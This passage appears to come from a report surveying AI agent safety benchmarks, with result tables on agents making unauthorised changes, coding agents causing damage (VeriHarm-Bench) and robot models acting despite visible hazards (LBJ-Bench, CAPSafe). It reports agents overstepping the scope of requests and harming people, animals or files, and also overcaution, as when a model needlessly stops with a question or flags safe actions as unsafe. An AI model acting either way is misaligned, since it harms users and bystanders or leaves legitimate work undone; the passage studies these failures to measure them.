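| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 17.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
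| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% | 37.8% |
| GLM-5 | 89.0% | 11.9% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes about three times as often. Someone choosing a model by its success rate would miss this difference. The developers of several of these models have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

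Overall, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, and half of those runs had one that outsiders could see, such as an email to a customer. Among successful runs the rate was 12.8%, but this is inflated by the ambiguous tasks, which count as successes even when the model guessed. On the clear tasks alone, it was 4.1%. Most unauthorised changes in this study therefore came from acting on unclear requests, and extra changes alongside a properly completed task were less common.

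Agents made unauthorised changes about twice as often when the object belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as when it stood alone. Finding a related ticket gives an agent one more thing it can change.

The researchers also counted the clear tasks in which the agent needlessly ended with a question and changed nothing. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the fewest unauthorised changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore scored well partly because it held back on tasks it should have done.

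People don't always agree on what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's answers. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority matched the benchmark on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, so even a careful scope list will contain items that reasonable users dispute.

VeriHarm-Bench tests agents that write and run shell scripts, which can delete files or change permissions. Each task has one program that checks whether the agent did the job and another that checks for a particular kind of damage. Chen, Wei and colleagues started with 200 ordinary tasks. Two language models reworded them slightly, without asking for anything harmful, until a weaker agent both completed the task and caused the damage. The same two models then scored the results, and the researchers kept the 150 best.

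| Model | Tasks completed | Completed with the damage | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

These four models were not used to build the benchmark and are stronger than those that were. On average, they completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the damage. This shows that stronger models often repeat the mistakes of weaker ones. It doesn't show that coding agents cause damage more than half the time in normal use, because every task had already led a weaker agent to do harm.

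The damage checks also have limits. Annotators considered 21 of a sample of 25 chosen tasks valid, so some of the recorded harm may be something a user would accept. But each check looks for only one kind of damage, and only in the final state, so it would miss the deletion of a different file or a permission that the agent loosened and later restored.

### Hazards already in the room

The coding agent that emptied a file created the problem itself. A robot can also encounter a hazard that already exists, such as a lit burner or a cat in front of an oven. Tests should treat these cases separately because they call for different behaviour. An agent can usually finish the job without making unnecessary changes, but an existing hazard may leave no safe way to finish it. If the door in the errand were locked, plan A would be the only way to the desk, and the robot should decline.

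*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LBJ-Bench, a benchmark with 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm, so the only safe response is to decline. In one, the instruction is to close a microwave, but a cat is in the way of the door. Another 12 scenes require the same kinds of actions with nothing at risk. A program checks the positions and states of the objects after every step to decide whether harm occurred.

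Chang and colleagues asked twelve vision-language models whether carrying out each instruction would be risky. They then gave the models control of a robot arm in the same scenes. A run counted as failed if the model neither caused the harm nor declined because of the danger.

| Model | Judged risky when asked | Declined because of the danger | Failed | Caused the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
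| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 35.2% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 22.0% | 69.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |
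| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 0.4% | 92.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 83.5% | 16.5% |

Most of the models could recognise the danger when asked but often ignored it while controlling the robot. GPT-6 Luna judged 95.6% of the instructions risky but caused the harm in 63.4% of runs. In about half of all harmful runs, the model never mentioned the danger or whoever was at risk. In another 16%, it saw a danger, tried to work around it, and caused the harm anyway. GPT-6 Astra, for example, planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it with the microwave door.

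Some of the instructions are plainly harmful, such as putting a knife on a baby. In 34 scenes, the most relevant to incomplete goals, the instruction sounds harmless and only the picture shows the danger. The models caused the harm in 49.7% of runs in these scenes, compared with 25.2% when the original instruction made the harm obvious.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. Reminding them that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings lowered the overall rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. That reminder is easy to add, but someone has to know what kind of danger to mention, and it's unclear whether it would help protect objects such as a vase.

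Chang and colleagues also tested eight robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The eight were OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π₀, π₀.₅, a safety-trained version of π₀.₅, and versions of OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅ that the researchers had trained further on harmless tasks. The policies' training contained no examples of refusing, and they almost never held still.

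OpenVLA caused harm in only 1.1% of runs, but it also failed every control scene, so its low harm rate reflects inability rather than caution. With further training, the policies completed more of the control scenes and also did more harm, with the rate for π₀.₅ rising from 19.0% to 34.6%. A robot that seems safe because it is incapable may therefore become more dangerous as it improves.

Most household jobs mix existing hazards with ones the robot creates. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) counts both. In one task, a robot has to heat a slice of potato. It should first remove a metal spoon that is already in the microwave, and by the end it should have turned off the microwave and closed the fridge. Scenes have about 12 hazards on average, 5 during the job and 7 afterwards, and every job has at least one safe solution. The models receive a written description of the room,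 so errors in visual recognition can't cause them to miss a hazard.

Farag and colleagues tested nine language models. Gemini 3 Pro completed the most jobs safely, at 78.2%, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and five open models all scored below 65%. When Gemini 3 Pro judged actions one at a time, it recognised 99.2% of the unsafe ones. But it also labelled 22.7% of the safe actions unsafe, so a robot that relied on those judgements would refuse many harmless requests.
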